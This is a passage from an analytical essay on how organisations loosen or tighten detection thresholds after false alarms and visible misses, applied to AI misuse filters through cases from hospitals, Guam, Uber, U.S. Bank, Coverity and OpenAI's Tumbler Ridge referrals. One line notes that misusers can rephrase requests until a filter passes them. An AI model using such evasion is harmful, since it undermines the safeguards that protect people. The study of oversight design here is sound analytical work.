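Evidence on changes to the alarm settings themselves comes largely from interviews. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, interviewed 27 intensive care nurses in southwest China. One compared fatigue to building up a tolerance, in which "your threshold for alarms increases". The nurse was describing reduced alertness rather than a looser criterion, and the monitor's limits had not changed.

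Other nurses did describe changes to the machines. One would silence an alarm that kept sounding for a patient who had been there for days. Another had seen colleagues turn off blood pressure monitoring, which meant no alarm would sound even if the pressure collapsed. A nurse with her back to the patient missed a sudden drop because the alarm was silenced. The team resuscitated the patient, who did not recover fully. The nurse who silenced repeated alarms had once caught a similar drop after a run of false alarms, and admitted that the patient might have died if the monitor had been muted that time. Almost all the nurses said their units had no formal written rules for managing alarms.

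These accounts establish that some nurses loosen or disable alarms because of false positives, but they can't show how often this happens or how many emergencies go unnoticed as a result.

Changing a limit can also be good practice. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* (Lu, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 15 nurses in Taiwan. One had started with the standard limits and learned to set them a bit wider for stable patients, but not for those in critical danger. Signal detection theory supports this, since an emergency is less likely in a stable patient. Nurses who had seen patients die after a slow response said they had become more vigilant. This fits the argument about one-sided complaints, under which a visible miss makes people more cautious, but the nurses described checking patients more often and did not mention tightening the limits.

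Training can cut false alarms without suppressing true ones. Yousefinya, Torabizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, taught nurses in an Iranian intensive care unit to prepare electrodes properly and to adjust alarm limits and delays. Between 100 hours of observation before the training and 100 hours after, false alarms fell from 552 to 255, while true alarms rose from 141 to 262. Nurses responded to 62% of alarms, up from 43%. Sicker patients in the second period could explain some of the rise in true alarms, but a general loosening of the limits would not.

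### Boston's deliberate change of limits

Boston Medical Center revised its alarm settings as a matter of policy, in a trial that Whalen and colleagues published in 2014. According to 24x7 Magazine (2015), a task force had been making small changes for a couple of years, and it sped up in 2010 after a negative news report about alarms at another local hospital. Also in 2010, the press covered the death of a patient at a medical centre where nobody on the unit recalled hearing the repeated low-heart-rate alarms. Federal investigators linked the death to alarm fatigue. Publicity about a missed emergency can lead to looser alarm criteria as well as tighter ones when people blame the miss on too many alarms.

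ECRI's *Getting a Handle on Telemetry Alarms*, from a patient-safety nonprofit, describes the six-week trial on a general cardiology unit. The hospital made several changes at once:

- It lowered the low-heart-rate limit from 50 to 45 beats a minute and raised the high limit from 120 to 130.
- It upgraded heart-rate warnings to "crisis" alarms, which a nurse had to deal with immediately. Previously, these alarms had stopped by themselves when the reading returned to normal.
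- It turned some other warnings into silent messages.
- It had staff replace patients' electrodes every 24 hours.

Becker's Hospital Review reports that the hospital introduced a new audible alarm for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Audible alarms fell by 89%, from 87,823 a week to 9,967.

Only the wider limits and the silent messages loosened the criterion. The upgrade to crisis alarms probably accounted for much of the drop in alarms. Before it, an alarm could sound, stop and sound again all day without anybody fixing the cause. Afterwards, a nurse had to treat the patient or adjust the settings, and a second nurse had to approve any adjustment. Boston also gave accelerated ventricular rhythm the highest alarm level, which somewhat puzzled Drew and colleagues, whose own hospital had silenced it. Pressure from false alarms evidently doesn't determine whether a hospital will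 loosen or tighten its criteria.

ECRI reports that the trial did not harm patient safety, and Becker's says that nobody attributed any adverse events to the changes. Paine and colleagues also report no increase in adverse events, but they did not count the trial among the four intervention studies they judged to have a lower risk of bias.

Six weeks on one unit was too short to detect rare misses. If the unit normally had one serious missed emergency a year and the new settings quadrupled that rate, the expected number in six weeks would be about 0.46, with a 63% chance of seeing none. When no events occur, the 95% upper limit on the expected number is about three, so a six-week trial with no missed emergencies could not, on that count alone, rule out a rate of one every two weeks. The hospital later extended the approach to its nine other telemetry areas. A full year with no missed emergencies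 in any of the ten areas would have lowered the upper limit to about 0.3 per area per year.

An older randomised trial did find harm. Paine and colleagues describe how Rheineck-Leyssius tested a lower limit for oxygen alarms in 1997 among patients recovering from surgery. Lowering the limit from 90% to 85% cut alarms by 61%, but patients had significantly more episodes of genuinely low oxygen, presumably because staff had been using the earlier alarms to step in before oxygen fell further. The trial measured oxygen as well as alarms, and it is the clearest evidence in the hospital literature that loosening a criterion can do harm.

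*Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* (McCauley, Schroeder and colleagues, 2021) describes a newborn unit at the Mayo Clinic that aimed to cut one type of oxygen alarm from 14 to 7 per patient-hour. The unit also tracked how long the babies' oxygen stayed in the target range, in case the new settings did harm.

Looser limits do not necessarily cure alarm fatigue. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016) changed the default alarm settings in an intensive care unit and trained the nurses, but concluded in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* that this was not enough.

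### From the ward to the misuse filter

The hospital studies support one step of the argument about AI filters, which is that people who face many false positives change the settings, sometimes officially and sometimes by pressing a mute button. The findings on slower responses apply only where human reviewers handle the flags, because fatigue does not affect a misuse classifier that blocks requests automatically.

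The largest difference is that a nurse who answers an alarm usually learns within minutes whether it was real, while a misuse team may never learn what a user did with an answer, or even whether a flagged user meant harm. AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017) gives a mean response time of just over ten minutes in a later study at the children's hospital, but somebody did eventually look at the patient. If the monitor misses an emergency, staff will often discover the collapse because the patient is still in the bed.

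Hospitals do not see all their misses either. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, received reports of 98 serious alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, including 80 deaths. Zhu and colleagues cite an estimate that the true number may be up to ten times higher. If that estimate is right, the visibility of misses, r, could be as low as 0.1, which would raise the criterion half as far as the r of 0.01 in the earlier example. The comparison is rough, because ward staff know of events that nobody reports nationally. Shah and Senapati (2026), in *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure*, warn that hospitals without routine audits don't detect weaknesses until a serious event occurs.

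Both errors also affect nurses. A false alarm interrupts them, but a missed alarm may kill a patient in their care, and the nurses in Taiwan described lasting remorse. A biologist whose harmless question is blocked has no comparable reason to worry about harmful questions the filter lets through. User complaints should therefore create more pressure for leniency than nurses' complaints do.

A hospital can estimate the effect of a new alarm limit from old recordings with more confidence than an AI company can estimate the effect of a looser filter from old logs. Changing the limit doesn't change a patient's heartbeat, but people who want to misuse a model can rephrase a request until it passes. A looser filter may therefore let through more harmful requests than past traffic would suggest.

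Alarm studies are less useful for dangerous-capability evaluations, because a handful of results a year is too few to cause fatigue. The closest parallel is the children's hospital's rule that a nurse needs a physician's order to change a limit, so the person the alarm disturbs cannot loosen it alone. An AI developer that sets its own thresholds, and is itself delayed when a model crosses one, has no such separation unless it creates one.

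## Detection systems that were loosened to stop nuisance alarms

Requiring a second person's approval does not always stop people from loosening a criterion. In the 1990s, staff at the radar facility on Guam were getting too many nuisance alarms from a system that warns controllers when an aircraft is flying too low. They proposed switching off nearly all of it, and a regional office of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, approved. On August 6, 1997, with the alarms still off, Korean Air flight 801 flew into a hill about three miles from Guam's airport, killing 228 of the 254 people on board.

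### Low-altitude warnings on Guam

Guam's minimum safe altitude warning (MSAW) system originally covered a circle with a radius of 55 nautical miles. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000) describes new software, prepared in March 1993, that suppressed every alert within 54 miles of the radar. This left a ring one mile wide, less than 4% of the original area and far from the runway. The software went into use in February 1995. The NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997) adds that the staff involved reportedly meant the change to be temporary until somebody found a better solution, but no document records their agreement.

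The FAA had several chances to reverse the change. A team that evaluated the facility in July 1995 noted that the alerts were off but listed this as "informational", so nobody had to follow it up. An April 1997 evaluation did not mention that they were off. The FAA had also reviewed the system's settings nationwide, at the NTSB's request, after a fatal crash at Dulles airport. It reported checking the alignment of the landing zones at all 190 facilities, including Guam, and the NTSB closed the matter.

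An earlier, publicised miss had already led the FAA to tighten its national guidance. In 1989 a USAir jet struck four cables while approaching Kansas City, inside a zone where the system suppressed alerts to reduce false ones. The NTSB asked the FAA to keep such zones as small as possible, and by October 1993 the FAA had changed its guidance. The NTSB accepted this response in January 1994, the same month that the FAA's technical centre delivered the new software to Guam. The stricter guidance did nothing to stop the alarms that Guam's controllers were hearing.

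Investigators later ran the original settings on the data from flight 801 and found that the system would have given a visible and audible warning 64 seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that this was enough time for the radar controller to alert the tower, the tower to alert the crew, and the crew to climb. The agency put most of the blame on the crew's handling of the approach, but listed the suppressed alarms as a contributing cause.

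The warning might not have prevented the crash anyway. A separate display showed one about six seconds before the crash, but the controller had stopped monitoring the flight. The year before, a small plane had crashed in Maryland after setting off four low-altitude alerts. None of the controllers interviewed remembered seeing or hearing them. An investigator found that somebody had covered the radar room's only speaker for these alerts with heavy paper and tape.

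Guam's controllers could not easily see what they were missing, because a suppressed alert leaves no record. An aircraft that flew too low and recovered would have looked like any other arrival. Seventeen days after the crash, the FAA restored the system with adjusted settings that still produced about 18 nuisance alarms a day, so a milder change had probably been available from the start.

### A one-second delay in Tempe

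In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports, from the car's data, that the sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and discarded her previous path each time. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but, by design, delayed braking for one second.

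Uber called this delay "action suppression". It told investigators that it had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. During that second, either the software was supposed to check the hazard and look for a way round it, or the human operator was supposed to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the second began. When it ended, the car could no longer avoid a collision within the braking limits Uber had set. The software was designed to slow the car gradually in that situation and sound an alert, not to brake hard, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

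By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car would have hit the pedestrian at about 18 mph if it had reached the hardest braking Uber allowed as soon as it recognised the emergency. Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, and under that limit the car would have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. She might have died even without the delay.

The changing classifications were a failure of discrimination, while the delay was a matter of the criterion, since the car had to detect an emergency for a full second before acting. The two were probably connected, because a detector this unstable is likely to produce many false alarms, which would make a delay attractive. False alarms are also dangerous on a road, because a car that brakes suddenly for no reason may be hit from behind.

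Uber relied on the operator to catch whatever the software missed. The operator was looking at a phone, which the NTSB named as the probable cause of the crash. A more attentive operator might have saved the woman's life, but would also have made the flaw harder to notice, because whenever an operator braked first, nobody would have found out what the car would have done alone.

Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted automatic braking. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* attributes this to possible radar interference, so it doesn't count as a response to false alarms. After the crash, a widely publicized miss, Uber made the factory system available again and changed its own software to keep a record of an object's path and to brake hard even when that could only soften a collision. These changes improved the detector and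 tightened the criterion at the same time.

The Tempe case is weaker evidence of loosening than the Guam case, because the delay shows where Uber had set its criterion but not that the company had ever used a stricter one.

### Alert quotas at U.S. Bank

American banks must report to the Treasury any transaction they suspect is linked to crime. U.S. Bank used software that scored transactions by how unusual they were for the customer. It investigated a fixed number of alerts each month, rather than all those above a certain score. U.S. Bancorp's *Form 8-K* (2018) includes a statement of facts that the bank's parent company accepted in a settlement with prosecutors. According to the statement, the bank cut this quota from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as it grew.

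In its memos, the bank typically explained the cuts as a way to free investigators for alerts from a second set of 22 rules that were more likely to detect suspicious activity. Moving staff to a better detector is sensible, but the bank also capped the six rules that produced the most alerts, and it acknowledged in documents from as early as 2005 that the limits increasingly depended on how many investigators it had.

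A quota makes the criterion depend on traffic volume. In the earlier example, cutting the misuse classifier's flags to about a third, as U.S. Bank did with its first set of alerts, raised the miss rate from 7% to 16%. If traffic then doubled under the same quota, the miss rate would reach about 24%, even if nobody changed a setting.

Unlike the controllers on Guam, the bank's staff could see some of what their system missed. From at least 2007 they sampled transactions just below the alert limits and investigated them as if the system had flagged them. The table shows what they found, along with the results of a later review that the bank's regulator required.

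| Source of the cases | Cases examined | Cases that led to a report |
|---|---|---|
| Tests up to October 2009 | 47 | 17, or 36% (an internal memo gave 26%) |
| Tests on four rules in the year to November 2011 | Not given | 30–80%, depending on the rule |
| Later review of six-month periods | 24,179 | 2,121 reports, about one for every 11 alerts |

*Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), by FinCEN, the Treasury agency that receives these reports, gives an average of 50% for the tests in the year to November 2011. These alerts could hardly be called nuisances. It is not surprising that the later review had a lower yield, since it reached further below the old limits and included money transfers that the bank had never monitored. A report records a suspicion rather than a proven crime, so these figures don't show how many launderers the bank missed.

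Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but in April 2012 the bank stopped the tests instead. U.S. Bancorp accepted that the main reason was that the tests kept finding suspicious activity that the bank lacked the staff to deal with. The minutes recorded a different reason, that most of the customers identified in the tests would eventually cross the threshold anyway, but this was based on a small sample in which fewer than half had done so.

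The argument about one-sided complaints assumes that people loosen a criterion because they cannot see the misses. People at U.S. Bank saw the misses and kept the criterion loose, because the bank paid for every investigation while others bore most of the harm from laundered money. Customers' complaints about false positives played no obvious part. The bank then lowered r, the visibility of misses, by ending the tests that had revealed them.

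Replacing the monthly quota with a fixed score did not help much either. Staff made the change in early 2013 on the orders of a new compliance officer, but they chose a score that would produce about as many alerts as the quota had, roughly 500 a month. The monthly total stayed between 380 and 610. The caps on the second set of tools lasted until 2014. In June 2013, more than 57,000 customers triggered alerts for wire transfers, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

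Senior compliance staff hid the limits from the bank's regulator until an examiner who had once worked at the bank began asking questions in 2014. The parent company paid $613 million in penalties. In *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2018), the chief prosecutor accused the bank of running its programme "on the cheap". The bank employed about 30 investigators in 2012 and 228 by the time of the settlement.

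### Bug finders that developers stop reading

Coverity sells a tool that searches computer code for bugs without running it. In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey and colleagues, 2010), the tool's developers defend their usual practice of reducing false positives even when that means finding fewer bugs.

Their reason is that people ignore a tool they don't trust. In their experience, problems start when more than about 30% of reports are false. Real bugs get lost among the false reports, and programmers begin to dismiss complicated but correct ones, which lowers their trust further. Coverity aims to keep false reports below 20% for its established checks.

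Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often people act on the reports. Suppose a strict setting finds 90% of bugs but programmers act on only half of its reports, while a looser one finds 70% and they act on 80%. Programmers would then fix 45% of the bugs under the strict setting and 56% under the looser one. If they acted on 70% of the strict setting's reports instead, they would fix 63% of the bugs, more than under the looser setting.

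Coverity has also dropped checks that found real errors. For many years it gave up on looking for concurrency errors, in which parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other. These errors were not too difficult to find, but they were hard to explain to many users, and users tend to label a report they don't understand as false. Bessey and colleagues at first hoped to eliminate false positives with better technology, but came to think this was impossible because of how people react to reports. A developer who counts complaints will therefore count some correct detections as errors.

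Missed bugs rarely cause complaints. A fault in an early research version made the tool ignore most uses of arrays, a basic way of storing data, for more than nine months before anybody noticed. Potential customers sometimes expose a few misses by planting bugs or checking whether the tool finds a bug that recently hurt them, but they mostly do this before a sale.

Tightening a detection system can even look like failure. At one company, an early version of the tool found about 2,400 errors, and programmers fixed about 1,200 of them. Then the company upgraded to a version that found 3,600. The manager was furious, partly because the new total seemed to undo the team's work. Some customers never upgrade, because that guarantees the number of known bugs will fall. Coverity tries to keep each release from changing more than 5% of the results, which rules out some improvements to the analysis.

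The case for leniency is strongest where a miss does little damage. Haldar's blog post *Bug finding and static analysis in the real world* summarises a study at Google in which very few of the bugs found were serious or caused problems in production. The study attributed this to Google's other checks on code, such as human review, automated tests and gradual releases. But some bugs are much worse. One of Coverity's simplest checks, which a developer wrote as a quick exercise, found an error in a widely used graphics system that let any local user take full control of the machine.

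Coverity's 20% target would be a mistake for a misuse filter. A tool can report many bugs with few false positives because bugs are common in large programs, but misuse is rare. In the running example, the classifier would have to raise its criterion to about 3.9 to reduce false flags to 20% of all flags, and it would then miss 82% of harmful requests. The argument about trust, like the findings on alarm fatigue, applies only where people review the flags.

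### What disasters leave out

Guam, Tempe and U.S. Bank are well documented because people died or a bank broke the law. Investigators could demand records, and they looked for weaknesses in the detection system. Hardly anyone does this for a system that has had no accident. The three cases show that organisations set detectors leniently to avoid false alarms or the cost of checking alerts, and that this can do serious harm, but they don't show how often it happens.

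To estimate how risky it is to loosen a detection system, somebody would have to count the loosened systems that had no disaster. Even a complete list of such disasters would not be enough, because an average of two a year could come from 100 loosened systems with a 2% annual risk each, or from 20 with a 10% risk each.

After the Guam crash, the FAA checked the warning software at its other radar facilities. According to the NTSB, all but 2 of the 192 systems in service were working properly. That count may not have revealed suppressed warnings, since Guam's software had worked exactly as its programmers intended and had passed earlier inspections. The FAA then sent aircraft to test the warnings at 23 sites and, according to the NTSB's chronology, discovered a suppressed area at Florence, South Carolina, that it had not known about.

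One site in 23 is about 4%, but with so small a sample, the true share could be anywhere from 0.1% to 22%, even if the FAA had picked the sites at random. It is also unclear whether nuisance alarms were the reason at Florence. They were the reason at Aspen, in the Colorado mountains, where the FAA had taken the warnings out of service. But it had told pilots, so they at least knew not to rely on the warnings.

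Some lenient settings were mistakes. After a jet crashed near Houston in 1998, investigators found that the warning altitude for the runway was set at 100 feet instead of 402. At a control tower and a radar facility elsewhere, staff working from confusing manuals had entered altitudes hundreds of feet too low. An investigator who finds a lenient setting after a crash therefore needs evidence of why someone chose it. In the Guam case, the FAA acknowledged that it had made the change to stop nuisance alarms.

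Coverity's account doesn't depend on a disaster, but it is biased because it comes from a company that succeeded. Coverity had about 700 customers by the end of 2009, and its developers credit their low rate of false positives for part of that success. Firms that followed the same policy and failed have less reason to write about it. Coverity also loses sales when its reports annoy people, while its customers suffer most of the damage from bugs it misses. Its developers warn against drawing lessons from a single company.

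Accident reports are also a poor source of cases in which someone tightened the criteria. If the FAA had restored Guam's alarms in 1996 and a controller had warned flight 801 in time, there would have been no crash to investigate, and few people outside the facility would have heard about the change.

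## The view that criteria tighten as well as loosen

People who expect criteria to tighten as well as loosen point out that misses do surface, often dramatically. A biologist whose question is blocked files a bug report, but a family whose child is killed may go to the newspapers, the courts and the government. One such case can outweigh thousands of complaints. Criteria would then loosen as complaints pile up and tighten after each disaster. They could even grow steadily stricter if every disaster led to rules that nobody dared to repeal.

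Criteria can tighten even if most misses stay hidden. If staff learn of one miss in a hundred but public outrage makes them give it a hundred times its true weight, they will end up with the right criterion by accident. Outrage could just as easily make them overcorrect or undercorrect for the hidden misses.

### What people do when targets become rare

Two well-known sets of experiments on rare targets found opposite effects. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools on a screen cluttered with other objects, a task loosely modelled on baggage screening. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports their main result, that people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

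*How one block of trials influences the next*, a study of skin-lesion images, attributes this "low-prevalence effect" largely to a change of criterion. People demand more evidence before they report a target, so misses rise and false alarms usually fall. They also give up searching sooner. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

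Some of this loosening is the correct response to a low base rate. In the formula for the best criterion, cutting the base rate from 50% to 1% multiplies β by 99, regardless of how bad each error is. When d′ is 3, that moves the criterion by about 1.5, while a rise in misses from 7% to 30% corresponds to a shift of only about 0.95. With that d′, people in the experiment would have loosened less than the formula recommends.

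*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari et al., 2018) found, conversely, that people tightened their criteria when what they were looking for became rare. Participants saw a long series of dots ranging from very purple to very blue and said whether each one was blue. When the researchers gradually made blue dots rare for some participants, those participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, even when the researchers warned them about the effect or paid them to resist it. Similarly, when threatening faces became rare, people started to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they started to reject innocuous ones.

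Members of both teams then worked together to find out why their results differed. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) varied whether people learned after each answer if it was right. When targets were rare, people loosened their criterion if they got feedback, as in Wolfe's experiments, and tightened it if they didn't, as in Levari's. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) studied the same question with experts and novices judging images of blood cells.

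The 2021 result bears directly on misuse filters because the direction of drift depended on what people learned about their errors. The people who received accurate feedback about both kinds of error were the ones who loosened, which seems to count against the hope that feedback will keep a filter strict. The likely reason is that when targets are rare, even complete feedback is almost all about false alarms. Suppose somebody makes mistakes on 7% of targets and 7% of harmless images. In 1,000 images, half of them with targets, that person will hear about 35 misses and about 35 false alarms. If only 1% have targets, the same person will hear about 69 false alarms and, on average, less than one miss.

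*You shall not pass*, a set of experiments on spotting fake identity cards, started from similar reasoning. Its researchers predicted that feedback would increase the shift in criterion, because people who rarely see a fake are told less often that they have made an error. They report a shift in the expected direction.

If people loosen their criterion because they see few misses, showing them more misses should tighten it. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis, describes a test of this by Schwark and colleagues, who falsely told participants that some of their correct "no target" answers had been misses. Targets were as rare as before, but people flagged more images and found more of the targets. Wolfe's group got a similar effect without deception, by inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback. The stricter criterion carried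 over into the next stretch of rare targets.

The bursts were the only one of several remedies that worked, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Making people respond more slowly or search in pairs did not help. The bursts also increased false alarms, as one would expect if they changed people's criterion rather than improved detection.

The meta-analysis attributes both results to participants' expectations. Participants who heard about more misses, or had just seen many targets, concluded that targets were more common than they were. A publicised attack might likewise make dangerous users seem more common to a safety team, rather than make each miss seem worse. If so, the effect should fade as months pass without another such attack.

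None of these experiments reproduces the one-sided feedback that a misuse team gets. Lyu and colleagues compared accurate feedback on everything with no feedback. One-sided feedback should loosen a criterion at least as much as complete feedback does, since people no longer hear about even the occasional miss, but that is an inference. Like the findings on alarm fatigue, these results concern human judgement, so they apply to the people who review flags, label training examples or choose the threshold, not to the classifier.

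### Child protection after Baby P

In child protection, the visible error is usually missed abuse. Peter Connelly, a 17-month-old boy whom the press called Baby P, died in London in August 2007 with more than 50 injuries. Social workers, doctors and police had seen him about 60 times in the previous eight months. The case became a national scandal in November 2008, when the trial over his death ended and newspapers could report it. The government then removed the head of the local children's services.

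A council that thinks a child is in danger can ask a court for a care order. Cafcass, the public body that represents children in England's family courts, recorded about 6,500 such applications in the year to March 2009 and about 8,800 the following year, a rise of 36%. The timing fits the view that visibility matters, because the rise followed the publicity rather than the death 15 months earlier. But part of the rise was a recovery from a dip in 2008, after the government sharply increased the court fees that councils paid.

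Applications kept rising, passing 11,000 in 2012–13 and reaching about 14,600 in 2016–17 before falling slightly. That looks more like a lasting change than a temporary one. But one scandal can hardly explain eight years of growth. Over the same period, councils cut early help for families and more families fell into hardship, so the number of children in real danger may also have grown.

A change in the number of applications or flags does not prove that criteria changed. The results of investigations are a little more informative. Department for Education figures show that councils opened about 127,000 investigations into possible serious harm in 2012–13 and about 201,000 in 2018–19. The share that led to a formal child protection conference fell from 47% to 38%. If the only change had been more children in danger, that share should have held steady or risen. The fall suggests that social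 workers were investigating on weaker evidence, unless the conferences had become more selective.

*The Munro Review of Child Protection* (2011), which Eileen Munro wrote for the government, described how inquiries into deaths had added layers of procedure and how fear of blame encouraged defensive practice. Parents who suffer a needless investigation have much less influence. Family courts sat largely in private, and reporting restrictions stopped most parents from telling their story in the press. Social workers are therefore in the opposite position to the misuse team, because their misses are reported in the press while their false positives stay hidden.

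### The delayed drug and the dangerous one

Critics of drug regulation have made the same argument for decades. When the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug that turns out to be dangerous, doctors can often trace the injuries to it, and Congress asks who approved it. When the agency delays a good drug, deaths during the delay are recorded as ordinary deaths from the disease. Refusing a drug corresponds to flagging a request, so people see the regulator's misses but not its false positives. Critics therefore expect regulators to demand too much evidence.

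*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) uses estimates of how much death and disability each disease causes to calculate which approval threshold would do patients the least harm overall. A conventional trial accepts a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does nothing. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and had no good treatment, the best threshold was around 25%, so the usual standard was ten times too strict. For prostate cancer, the best threshold was between 1% and 2%, so the usual standard was slightly too lenient.

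These results support the critics only for the deadliest diseases. A regulator with a general bias towards caution would probably have been too strict for prostate cancer as well. It looks more like the regulator applied one conventional number to very different illnesses.

Another reply is that the FDA has asked for less evidence over time. Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim (2020), in *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983–2018*, found that about 81% of new drugs approved in 1995–1997 had support from at least two pivotal trials, the large studies meant to establish that a drug works, compared with 53% in 2015–2017. Both drug companies and patients wanted faster approvals. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the agency's headquarters to demand access to experimental treatments, and in 1992 the agency created a faster route for drugs against serious diseases. The protesters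 had made the harm caused by delay visible. Their success suggests that organised people can change which error officials see, so the visible error is not fixed for an industry.

### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

An AI company, OpenAI, had its own publicised miss in February 2026. Its automated systems look for users who may be planning violence, and human reviewers then decide whether to dismiss the case, ban the user or tell the police. The criterion for telling the police used to be an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, as The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* reports.

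In June 2025, the system flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI banned the account for "furtherance of violent activities" and considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but found no credible or imminent planning. On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed eight people. The victims were her mother, her stepbrother, a teaching assistant and five pupils aged 12 to 13.

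The detector found the account eight months before the attack, but the case was missed because of the criterion that OpenAI applied afterwards. Concern about false positives was one reason for the high bar. According to CGTN (2026), a spokesperson told The Verge that the company balanced privacy against public safety and wanted to avoid the unintended consequences of overly broad referrals.

OpenAI acknowledged its decision on February 20, after The Wall Street Journal reported it, and within days came under pressure to lower its threshold for referrals. Reuters' *Canada tells OpenAI to boost safety measures or be forced to* (2026) reports that Canadian ministers summoned the company's safety team on February 24 and threatened to legislate if it did not quickly improve its protocols. On February 26, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Evan Solomon, the minister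 for AI, in a letter that the criteria were now more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new protocol, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

That last statement is better evidence of tightening than a rise in referrals would be, because OpenAI applied the old and new criteria to the same case and got different answers. But OpenAI already knew how the case had ended, which made it easy to say it would have acted.

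The criteria tightened after the shooting, but the published wording barely changed. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) still gives "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others" as the test. The change was in how much evidence reviewers need before they decide that a conversation meets that test.

The shooting may not have caused all of the change. In a letter written 16 days after the attack, O'Leary dates the work with mental health and law enforcement experts to "several months ago", which suggests that OpenAI had started to revise its criteria before the shooting. The argument about one-sided complaints doesn't easily explain why a company would tighten its criteria before anybody had publicised a miss. But OpenAI had been facing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide since August 2025, and that public case may have prompted the earlier work.

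The pressure continued through the year. In March, Solomon announced that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had agreed to re-examine previously flagged cases under the new standard. OpenAI did not confirm this to BetaKit, which covered the talks in *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. DW quotes Altman's apology to the town for not having alerted the police. In September, British Columbia sued OpenAI in California, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*).

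OpenAI tightened other rules on October 30. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT would stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even if they showed no sign of violent intent. It would also give users of every age less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking. With these rules, OpenAI deliberately accepts false positives, so a teenager who asks about a historical weapon for homework will sometimes get a less useful answer.

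OpenAI disclosed on the same day that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, no number of conversations or users, and no count of arrests or charges. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell how much the criterion changed or how many of the people referred were harmless.

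A false referral can do far more harm than a blocked question. One of the cases OpenAI cited involves a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody, and his lawyer denies that he is guilty. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that mandatory reporting at a lower threshold could harm privacy, and compared it to Google monitoring and reporting on emails.

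These costs could eventually lead to looser criteria. OpenAI reviews each appeal from a banned user, which gives it a regular way to learn of wrongful bans. There is no comparable procedure for cases that a reviewer dismissed, since the user has nothing to appeal. The reported changes between February and October all tightened the criteria, but nine months is too short to tell whether the tightening will last or reverse.

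### Which error people see, and when

Child protection, drug approval and Tumbler Ridge all fit the rule that people who set a criterion adjust it to reduce whichever error is more visible to them. Under this rule, the first view is the special case in which misses are hidden. That view also predicts that a company will become stricter after a publicised miss, so the tightening at OpenAI is not evidence against it. The two views disagree about how often misses become public, and about whether the tightening that follows is large and lasting enough to cancel out the loosening between public misses.

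The miss in the Tumbler Ridge case was unusually easy to discover, because the attack happened in public, the police identified the attacker at once, and OpenAI already had a banned account to match with the name. But O'Leary admits in the letter that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching banned users failed to detect. The company found that account only after the attacker's name became public, and probably would not have found it without the attack.

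Someone who uses a model to help make a biological weapon might leave far less evidence. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, the FBI took almost seven years to name the scientist it held responsible. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody fell ill, and the authorities learned about the anthrax only after arresting members for the 1995 nerve-gas attack on the city's subway. A failed attack like that would be ideal feedback for a safety team, because it would reveal a miss with almost no loss of life, but it could easily go unnoticed. Even after an arrest, investigators would have to discover that the attacker had used an AI model, and the company would need to have kept the conversation.

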